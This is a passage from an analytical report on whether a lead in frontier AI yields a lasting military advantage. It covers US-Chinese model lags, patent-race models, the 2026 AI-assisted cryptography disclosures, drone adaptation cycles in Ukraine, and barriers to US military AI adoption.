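A follower can also reach the same result without taking anything from the leader. OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, but hid its method and its raw chain of reasoning. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, along with its weights and a description of how to train it. OpenAI then alleged that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, so R1 may not have been an independent rediscovery. Still, o1 had shown that the approach worked, and a follower that knows this can stop spending money on the alternatives.

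Secrecy and computer security don't slow a rival's own research. A leader can do that only by restricting what the research needs, and the main attempt is the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, which began in 2022. Fewer chips mean fewer experiments and smaller training runs, so the ban should slow independent discovery more than copying. Elbaum notes that the US lead in models has shrunk despite the ban.

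Epoch AI's estimates suggest that a follower can come close to the leader with much less training compute. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 16 times as many for GPT-5, which came out three months earlier and scores five points higher on the capabilities index. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. The comparison also doesn't show whether the saving came from distillation or from better training methods, which would reduce the compute everyone needs. It still suggests that a chip shortage leaves a follower months rather than years behind.

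### How far behind the followers are

The lag is the time between when the best model first reached a given score and when a follower reached it. The best measurements of it use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI has compared American and Chinese models in this way, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares closed models with open-weight ones.

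Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a different kind of test, the Arena leaderboard. Visitors to a website ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating for each model, similar to a chess rating.

| Comparison | Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese models | Epoch index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
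| Closed and open-weight models | Epoch index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points, on average |
| Best US and best Chinese model | Arena ratings, as Elbaum reports them | 2026 edition | 2.7 percent, down from 17 percent in 2023 |

Many claims that China has drawn level come from the Arena figure. If it compares ratings, a gap of 2.7 percent at a rating of about 1,500 is 40 points, and the American model would win about 56 percent of the votes, which is close to even. But both models can answer many of the questions people ask on a website well, so voters may be choosing on style. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing office, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, which matter more to a military rival than pleasant conversation does.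 The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the problems in those areas.

The Epoch lags are more informative, but they depend on small differences in score. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Kimi's score has an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. If the true score were 150, the comparison would be with GPT-5 and the lag would be more than eight months.

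A gap in points does not convert to months at a fixed rate either. Edwards and Emberson compare the eight-point gap in 2026 to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, yet they put the lag at only four months. Frontier capability hardly improved in the autumn of 2025 and then rose quickly. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found that open-weight models lagged by three months, so the lag has grown slightly, and each month of lag means a larger capability gap when progress is faster.

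A country with enough chips doesn't have to be further behind the frontier than the open-weight lag. Its government can download the best open model and start from there, even if the country has no significant AI laboratories. This holds only while somebody near the frontier keeps publishing weights.

Newer models have not settled whether Chinese AI has caught up with the US frontier. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks and had an incentive to pick ones that suit its model. Even so, Fable 5, the best of the American models, beat K3 on most of them.

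All these figures compare released models, but the leading laboratories' strongest models are unreleased. Holding American models back can make China look closer than it is. Suppose an American laboratory holds a finished model for three months before release and a Chinese one holds its model for one. If the public lag is four months, the lag between the finished models is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months. The American holding time may be growing. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which does America's code-breaking and electronic eavesdropping, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Elbaum's exclusive period for the Pentagon would add further delay.

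Espionage can make a state overestimate its lead. In AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, the technology theorist Eric Drexler points out that a government cannot know what a rival has developed in secret or stolen. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that went undetected in critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. A state that believes it is seven months ahead may have no lead, because its rival may have stolen its latest model.

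### When a lead lasts

Economists have studied a similar problem in patent races, where the law gives the whole prize to the first inventor. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole asked when a small head start is enough to end the contest.

In a simplified example, two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100. Each must complete ten steps in order, and each step takes a month and costs 5. Neither laboratory can work faster or copy the other. One is a single step ahead. If both continue, the leader wins after nine months, by which time the follower has spent 45 for nothing. The follower can foresee this, so it gives up immediately, although it is only a month behind. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small lead.

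Now one discovery replaces the ten steps, and each laboratory has a 10 percent chance of making it in any month, whatever it did before. A laboratory working alone would still need ten months and spend 50 on average. But a head start that has not yet produced the discovery gives no advantage. With both laboratories working, the race lasts 5.3 months on average. Each spends about 26 and, if a coin toss settles ties, has an even chance of winning 100. Each can expect to gain about 24, so both stay in the race.

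In the 1983 models, a follower can overtake the leader when progress depends on chance discoveries, or when the follower can work harder for a while before the leader notices. Secrecy protects the leader's methods, but a follower that cannot see how far behind it is may keep going when it would otherwise have given up. If the follower is secretive too, the leader may learn of its extra effort too late.

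*Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, models a race in which competitors must make several advances, and effort raises the chance of making the next one soon. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try hardest when they are close. A one-step lead is also harder to overcome near the end of the race. If two laboratories are equally likely to make each next advance, and the leader needs five more while the follower needs six, the follower wins 38 percent of the time. If the leader needs one and the follower two, the follower's chance falls to 25 percent. In Harris and Vickers's model, the follower's odds would be worse because the leader works harder.

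AI has features of both examples. Data centres and engineering experience accumulate step by step and are hard to copy, while new methods arrive partly by chance and rivals copy them within months. The lead changes often among American companies, which have roughly similar access to chips. In Epoch AI's data, the top score passed from Google to OpenAI, back to Google and again to OpenAI between November 2025 and March 2026, though most of these differences are within the margin of error. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips, and none has held the top score since 2023. If the winner really took everything, the first example would predict that they would give up, but they have not.

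Rivals close the gap partly because second place is worth a great deal. In the ten-step example, a follower that would earn 60 for finishing second would spend 50 to get it. A Chinese company that is seven months behind can still sell its models, and the Chinese armed forces can still use them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a defined finish, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. They think a decisive strategic advantage could be the finish in AI, but if AI does not provide one, the losers may eventually catch up. The patent models therefore support the winner-takes-all argument only if reaching some ability first ends the contest.

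### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Breaking an enemy's codes is an obvious candidate for such an ability, and in 2026 AI laboratories came close enough to doing so to worry the US government. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. To break RSA, one of the most common systems, an eavesdropper would have to recover two large prime numbers from their product. A large quantum computer could do this, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued "post-quantum" standards that rely on other mathematical problems. Most organisations had expected to take years to adopt them.

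At first the laboratories published what they found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers had discovered with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other targeted a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Neither attack affected any system in use.

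The companies were already discussing more serious results with the government in private. VandeHei reports that from the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. According to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic had been holding back such work since October, and Google's almost stopped in November. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

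On 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption at once. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call that night in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

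A day later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British had learned of it from their American partner through classified channels. The research mentioned in the headline is a set of papers Anthropic had published on 30 November about possible weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, which many people confused with the secret finding.

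On 5 December the two companies explained themselves in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and brought forward the planned upgrade of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

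Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the discoveries break them or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who advised people after receiving a briefing to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common system, was affected. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA still accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap in its guidance, which suggests that larger keys still offer some protection.

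The episode gives the winner-takes-all argument some support. A state that could secretly read its rivals' messages would gain an advantage that they could not detect and so could not counter. Even a short lead could have lasting value because, as the NSA warned, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and new encryption cannot protect messages that have already been collected. Exploiting the weakness may also take enormous computing power, which favours the countries with the most chips. The secret also held for months, even though three companies and at least two government agencies knew something of it.

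On the other hand, Anthropic and OpenAI made such discoveries separately within what they call "recent months", and a third company was making progress. If several laboratories come within reach of a breakthrough at about the same time, the first to make it keeps its advantage only until the next one does. It is less clear how far this applies to China. Anthropic and OpenAI have similarly strong models and comparable resources, and they hire from the same pool of researchers, so their success is less useful as evidence of what a laboratory with weaker models and fewer chips could do. They also have not revealed whether they found the same weakness.

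China might not need to find the method independently. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal it. That would be easier than stealing a model, because a mathematical method may fit in a few pages, so a limit on outgoing traffic would not help. The announcement also helped rivals, as o1 did in 2024, because every code-breaking agency now knows that a weakness exists and that AI can find it.

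The advantage ends when rivals find the weakness or when the targets replace the vulnerable encryption, whichever comes first. If the discovery dates from August 2026 and Chinese laboratories are seven months behind, they could make it in March 2027, before Anthropic and OpenAI are due to finish upgrading. A presidential order from June gives US agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange (the step in which computers agree on a secret key) on their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish everything. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, although about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. On those dates, the United States and China could each spend several years reading whatever slower organisations on the other side had failed to protect, and a faster upgrade would be worth more to the United States than a few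 extra months of secrecy.

The US government is pursuing both. Reuters reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography research in the AI industry and a rule giving it the first look at any significant finding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the government is right to make such decisions. But OpenAI and Anthropic warned in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs" and endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have a commercial interest in that argument, but restrictions would bind only the laboratories the US government can reach. They would protect a lead against theft and leaks but do little about a rival close to finding the same mathematics.

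## How quickly weapons are updated in wartime

A rival AI laboratory has to match the leader's model, but an army facing a new weapon only has to find a way to stop it, which may be much easier. Updating weapons quickly therefore gives one side a lasting military lead only if it improves them faster than the other side learns to counter them. The war in Ukraine provides the best direct evidence, because Russia and Ukraine have been redesigning their drones in response to each other since 2022.

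### One update cycle

Ukrainian drones and other sensors send tens of terabytes of data a day to Delta, a system that shows commanders the battlefield on a digital map. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officers and drone makers about what happens to the data next.

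A defence ministry team called Avengers, helped by volunteers and companies, labels the tanks, guns and trucks in the footage. A drone manufacturer asks for footage that matches its drone's camera and flying height, and trains a small recognition model on it inside the ministry's secure system. Avengers keeps a separate set of test pictures, including tanks in unusual colours, behind bushes and under anti-drone nets. The manufacturer then loads the model onto a cheap chip in the drone. When Russian crews respond with better camouflage or inflatable decoys, the model makes more mistakes, and footage of those mistakes is used in the next round of training.

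How quickly a weapon can be updated depends on what has to change. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of listening posts, uses AI to recognise aircraft by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, its team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, and then updates every post remotely. Hardware takes longer to update. Fitting one company's targeting kit to a new model of drone takes several weeks to a month.

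However, a quick software update may not restore the reaction time lost to faster drones. Zvook can detect a drone up to 4.8 kilometres away, and its warning appears in Delta within 12 seconds. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 240 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 72 seconds, which leaves a gun crew beside the listening post one minute to react. A jet-powered drone at twice the speed leaves 24 seconds, even if the software recognises it perfectly. The loss can be greater in practice. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that the faster drones can cut a crew's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

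Those attack drones are Gerans, which Russia developed from the Iranian Shahed. In CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* (2026), Bondar and Nicole Errera trace how Russia changed the drones' satellite-navigation antennas as Ukrainian jamming improved. A four-element antenna can resist jamming from three sources, and an eight-element one can resist seven. Geran antennas had four elements in mid-2023, eight in a circular layout by January 2025 and 16 by March 2025. Another 16-element design followed three months later. The first upgrade took about 18 months, and the next two took two or three months each. Even so, a Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks.

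### From jamming to fibre optics and AI guidance

Most drones at the front are much smaller than Gerans. A pilot steers a first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching video from its camera, usually over a radio link, and a portable jammer can cut that link within 200 to 300 metres of the vehicle it protects. Ukrainian operators told Bondar that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, though highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. These figures are broadly consistent with a February 2025 report by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence institute, that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Besides enemy jamming, drones fail because hills block the signal, pilots make mistakes, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes disable Ukrainian drones.

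Russia responded with a drone that unwinds a thin optical cable behind it. The cable carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Russian sources date its first combat use to 13 August 2024 in the Kursk region, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024). Both armies had spent heavily that year on jammers and on detectors that pick up a drone's radio signal, and The Kyiv Independent notes that neither device worked against the new drones. The cable can snap, which the head of the Russian manufacturer said happens in one or two of every ten launches.

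Defenders had to go back to finding the drone itself, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia's fiber-optic drones dodge jamming, but Ukraine hunts them* describes how they use infrared cameras and microphones to do so. Ukraine also copied the idea, and both sides used fibre-optic drones in large numbers in 2025, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor's *Drone warfare in Ukraine*. Russia made more of them, however, and doubled its output that September, 13 months after the first use. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* reported in September 2026 that fibre-optic drones had risen from about a fifth of all drones in Ukraine's National Guard to 70 percent. Russia lost its technical advantage once Ukraine had the same drones, but it kept its advantage in numbers for longer.

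AI guidance is another way around jamming. The pilot locks on to a target, usually from about a kilometre away, and software then steers the drone through the final approach. By the time the drone enters the jammed zone, it no longer needs the radio link. Bondar reports that this raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. Her figures come from interviews, some with companies that sell the technology, rather than from a controlled trial. A hit here means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may only damage a tank. In 2024 the Ukrainian armed forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million that Ukraine built that year.

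Cost also determines which of these methods an army can use widely. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* reported in May 2026 that the price of a 50-kilometre spool of fibre-optic cable had risen from about $300 to $2,500, while an ordinary radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. Bondar puts the price of an AI guidance module at $50 to $100. The table assumes that every type is built from the same $350 drone and that 80 percent of fibre-optic drones hit their targets, which is close to the highest rate possible given the manufacturer's figure for cable breaks.

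| Guidance | Cost of one drone | Share that hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | $350 | 10–15% | $2,300–3,500 |
| Radio, with AI for the final approach | $400–450 | 70–80% | $500–640 |
| Fibre optic, cable at $300 | $650 | 80% | $810 |
| Fibre optic, cable at $2,500 | $2,850 | 80% | $3,560 |

Fibre-optic drones cost far less per hit than radio-controlled ones at the old cable price, but they lose that advantage at the new price, at least over the longest distances. An expert quoted in The Moscow Times' *A revolution in drone warfare* (2026) said that Ukrainian drones hit their targets 80 percent of the time and Russian drones 25 percent. If that rate applies to Russian fibre-optic drones, each hit would cost $11,400 at the new cable price.

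Fog, darkness, camouflage and decoys can confuse AI guidance software, and jamming can still cut the pilot's link before the drone locks on. Russia has probably removed the pilot from one design, the V2U. In CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), Bondar reports that Ukrainian technicians examined downed V2Us and found no equipment for remote control, but enough computing power to recognise targets. Such a drone has no control link to jam, though nets and interceptors can still stop it.

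### The useful window

A new weapon gives an army a large advantage only between the time it has enough of them and the time the enemy has a working answer:

useful window = time until the countermeasure arrives − time needed to field the weapon at scale

Both times start with the weapon's first use. If the countermeasure takes four months and fielding takes three, the window is one month.

| Case | Countermeasure | Fielding at scale | Window |
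|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Both sides twice as fast | 2 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Only the attacker twice as fast | 4 months | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Only the defender twice as fast | 2 months | 3 months | none |

When both sides double their speed, each window of advantage is half as long. If the attacker also introduces new weapons twice as often, it gets twice as many windows, so its total time with an advantage stays the same. But shorter windows are harder to use. A three-week offensive fits into a one-month window but not a two-week one.

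The advantage can become nearly continuous when new weapons arrive quickly enough. Researchers at a Ukrainian defence ministry institute estimate that Ukraine usually needs four to six months to develop a working countermeasure, but that Russia can change its drones again after only two or three (Laichter 2026, *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*). Suppose Russia introduces a new modification every two and a half months, and each takes three months to field at scale and five months to counter. The first modification would be widespread and unanswered from month 3 to month 5, the second from month 5.5 to 7.5, and the third from month 8 to 10. Russia would be ahead 80 percent of the time, even though Ukraine eventually defeats every modification.

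Small changes in how quickly Ukraine responds greatly affect how long Russia is ahead. If Ukraine needs four months for each countermeasure, Russia is ahead only 40 percent of the time. If Ukraine needs six, the windows overlap and Russia is always ahead. In general, the attacker's lead becomes permanent when each window is at least as long as the gap between new weapons. The defender can also start work on countermeasures early. At a forum in Kyiv in September 2026, Maria Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian drone project, called for engineers to forecast Russian developments six months to a year ahead, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*.

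The calculation probably exaggerates Russia's advantage because many modifications defeat only one kind of defence. Extra antenna elements, for example, don't stop an interceptor from ramming a Geran. Three months is also an optimistic estimate for fielding a modification. On 15 October 2025, Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran with a satellite receiver that a factory had installed only a week earlier, but a new feature takes much longer to reach the whole fleet. In November 2023, somebody in Russia taped a mobile-phone modem to a Geran's tail, and 19 months later almost all Gerans carried a standard version. A countermeasure developed within six months would have been ready long before then. Gerans still carry the modem, so Ukraine apparently has no fully effective countermeasure.

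### Jet drones in 2026

The clearest recent test began when Ukraine had almost solved the problem of slower drones. Its air force reported stopping 94 percent of the 1,567 drones in an attack on 13 and 14 May 2026. Much of the improvement came from interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs about $2,300, compared with at least $35,000 for a Shahed-type drone.

Russia responded with jet-powered drones. It had already put a jet engine in the old Geran airframe, but the airframe could not withstand the stress of the higher speeds, so engineers designed two new models, the Geran-4 and Geran-5. By 22 August, *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (Rushton, 2026) described their growing use as one of the latest stages of the air war. A month later, the Sting's makers were moving a faster interceptor towards mass production.

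Ukrainian interception rates then rose quickly. President Volodymyr Zelensky put the September rate at about 55 percent. *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*, from the Armed Forces of Ukraine, gives 66 percent for jet-powered drones in October. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports 77 percent for a week in late November. On 6 December, the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80 percent (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

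The October announcement does not give the number of jets, but the combined total and the separate interception rates for jets and slower drones imply about 3,900.

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched per day | Share intercepted | Not intercepted per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 91 | 55% | 41 |
| October | about 127 | 66% | about 43 |
| 22–28 November | 161 | 77% | 36 |

*How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) argues that Ukraine had eroded much of the jets' advantage by the time Russian factories had greatly expanded production. The share of drones getting through did fall, but Russia launched so many more that the number getting through each day hardly changed between September and October, and fell only slightly in November.

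All these figures come from the Ukrainian side, and the interception rate varies greatly from one attack to the next. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* reported a rate of 84 percent on the last day of September, when the monthly average was 55. Drapatyi credited F-16 fighters from Ukraine's allies with shooting down 40 percent of the jet drones, and said there were problems with the supply of their missiles. The defence therefore depends partly on scarce foreign weapons, as well as on Ukraine's ability to design new ones quickly.

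### What carries over from one cycle to the next

A faster side's advantage grows over time if something it acquires in one update cycle makes the next one quicker or more effective. Combat data can do this. For example, Ukraine's labelled footage lets approved companies train models without first collecting their own. In the earlier example, if better data shortened Ukraine's countermeasure time from five months to four, it would halve the time Russia spent ahead.

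This advantage lasts only while the enemy lacks equivalent data, and Russia has been collecting its own. The Russian company Kronshtadt offers a system that retrains recognition models on footage from the user's own drones, and the maker of the Lancet attack drone appears to have trained its software on a wide range of Ukrainian and Western vehicles. Data also becomes outdated. In 2022 Avengers trained its first models on footage from fixed roadside cameras, which became much less useful when Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and the fighting moved to a front line. Bondar reports that an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software much harder to copy. Encryption does not stop an enemy from training its own model.

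The larger gap in data separates the Ukrainian and Russian armies from those of countries that have not fought such a war. Ukraine has begun to give allies controlled access to its datasets, according to Kasapoglu's *Ukraine Military Situation Report* (March 2026). This could help American developers more than Chinese ones, unless Russia shares similar data with China.

The effects of destroying enemy equipment can also accumulate. In March and April 2026, Ukrainian drones attacked nearly 80 Russian air-defence and electronic-warfare systems. Kyle Glen, an investigator at the Centre for Information Resilience, warned that each loss makes later raids more effective and could lead to a "cascading failure". That would give Ukraine a more lasting advantage than a better antenna would, because these systems are slow to replace.

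### Whether either side gained a lasting lead

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has kept a decisive lead in drones. Rob Lee, an expert on the Russian military at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, thinks Russia closed the gap with Ukraine for a time in 2025 but never overtook it. By May 2026 Ukraine was clearly ahead again, until Russia's jet drones broke through its air defences that summer. By December Ukraine's interception rate had recovered much of the way, but Russia was already using new, cheap cruise missiles.

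Fast iteration explains only some of these changes. Russia lost access to Starlink, the American satellite internet service that both armies had used to control drones. Over four months, it also recruited only 16 percent of the students it wanted as drone pilots, and its new central drone force took drones and operators away from ordinary brigades. An army can have a better drone and still lose ground because it lacks pilots or communications. Ukraine is also vulnerable to losing Starlink, as the brigade commander Yurii Fedorenko warned in September when he called for a replacement.

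### The United States and China

Russia's economy is roughly ten times the size of Ukraine's, yet Ukraine has kept up with Russia in drones. This counts against the idea that the stronger side in a technology race must widen its lead. But Ukraine had help that a weaker power might not get, including allied money, fighters and satellite communications. The American and Chinese economies are much closer in size, and each country can make most kinds of weapons itself.

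A war between the United States and China would also break the supply chains that have helped Russia and Ukraine keep up with each other. Russia and Ukraine both buy most of their optical cable from China, often from the same suppliers. More than half of the AI-related components that investigators identified in Russian drones came from US-based companies, and Russian developers build on open-weight models from American, French and Chinese companies. In a US-China war, each side could cut off the other's supplies. Copying would become harder, so a lead might last longer than it has in Ukraine.

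The value of fast updates also depends on how long the war lasts. A countermeasure that takes four to six months is useful in a war in its fifth year, but a battle over Taiwan might be decided within weeks. In that time, an army could update its detection software to recognise a new drone's sound, but it would have to fight mostly with the weapons it already had. If the war dragged on, the speed of production and redesign would matter much more. Bondar and Errera doubt that the United States, under its present procurement rules, could match Russia's pace. Even in a long war, much of the fighting would involve ships, submarines and long-range missiles, which take far longer to redesign than a drone made of foam and plywood.

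The war has barely tested what a lead in frontier AI might add, because Ukrainian companies deliberately use small models that fit on cheap chips and Russia does not compete at the frontier. A frontier model might instead help engineers examine a captured weapon and design a countermeasure. If both countries had such models, the useful window for a new weapon would shrink for both. If only the defender had one, and it cut the time for a countermeasure from five months to two and a half, the attacker in the earlier example would have no useful window, because each countermeasure would arrive before the new weapon was widespread.

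## What it takes to turn better AI into military strength

A frontier model does nothing for an army until soldiers can use it in a fight. Before that, somebody has to run the model on secure computers, give it military data, connect it to sensors and weapons, test the result, build the hardware in quantity and train people to use it. Call the time all this takes the adoption time. It can differ between two countries by more than the lag between their laboratories:

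leader's lead in the field = lag between laboratories + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

American models have led Chinese ones by about seven months on average. If the US military took five years to field a new ability and the Chinese military took four, China would field it five months earlier, despite getting the model later. If the US military took only three years, it would be 19 months ahead. These adoption times are invented, but Scharre's estimate that the US military is five to ten years behind the technology makes them plausible.

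### Eight barriers in the US military

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, August 2026) gives the most detailed account of where adoption stalls. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed American officials, drone makers and Ukrainian soldiers, and used autonomous drones as the test case. He describes eight barriers: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing and evaluation, integration, and human oversight.

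The first technical problems are computing power and data. Electricity shortages and local opposition have held up some American data centres, and Congress has yet to approve the Pentagon's request for its own. Data is even scarcer. The driverless-car company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, yet the cars still need help from remote staff in difficult situations. No army has comparable data for a battlefield. In 2024 the manager of a US Army AI project said that the Army's data was unlabelled and "spread out all over the place", and the Navy keeps only a tiny fraction of what its warships' sensors record.

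Small drones also cannot carry powerful computers. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition models that fit on them perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, and that models that can reason about a scene run far too slowly. A better frontier model therefore does little for a cheap drone until someone makes the model small enough to run on it. Unmanned jets have room for more computing power and better sensors, so he expects them to become autonomous first.

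Software that helps people choose targets has spread much faster. The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, uses AI to find targets in images. An official cited by Steckler said image recognition raised the number of targets users could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Processing a target can end in a decision not to strike it, but the gap still suggests that finding targets no longer limited the campaign, and that a better model would have added little without more aircraft, more munitions or quicker decisions. Steckler also notes that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

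New hardware has to get through Congress and the Pentagon's purchasing system. For more than a decade, the Air Force has tried to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on one better able to survive electronic warfare, but congressional committees have repeatedly stopped it. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of expendable autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, most of them Switchblade drones at roughly $100,000 each. Two officials told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause of the shortfall. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' existing contracts, and separate offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and its warhead.

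Money would not solve the industrial problem quickly. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day. Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the American commercial market and more than 80 percent of the world market, and American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare-earth minerals. Because the United States restricts Chinese parts in its weapons, building drones there is "literally 100 times more expensive", according to one manufacturer, though this is surely an exaggeration. A Ukrainian drone worker earns around $500 a month, while a comparable American earns more than $5,000. The AI boom has also worsened a shortage of engines, because builders of unmanned ships now compete with data centres for the same Caterpillar engines.

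Testing can take longer than design. The US Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 and it flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. The missile-defence system THAAD took three years to go from contract to first test and another 13 to enter service. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, because cheap drones, unlike fighter jets, can be abandoned if they fail. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his unit stops using whatever goes wrong.

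Integration covers what happens after delivery, including training, doctrine (the agreed way of fighting) and supply. Steckler's own branch is the best example, and it also shows how culture can hinder integration. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired Apache helicopters with drones, and its commander said that this raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat the idea with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone. The Shadow took too long to launch, could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle, and gave busy pilots another screen to manage. Some units deployed without their Shadows, yet the Army was still praising the programme in print in 2024 and kept it until 2025. Officers had few ways to report that it was failing, and the Army rewarded those who persisted. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly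 for its commitment to the pairing.

Commanders can also refuse a tool that works. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of a US warship put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

The last barrier is human approval. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Those waits depended on the rules commanders had set, so faster software would not have shortened them.

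Steckler provides examples rather than measurements, so we can't tell from his study which barrier causes the longest delay. He also chose many of the cases because they went badly. One that went well is the LUCAS, an attack drone that a tiny American company copied from the Iranian Shahed. It flew in combat less than a year after the company won a $30 million contract. The barriers are evidently much lower for a cheap, simple weapon that fits into the way a force already fights.

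### China's factories and its inexperience

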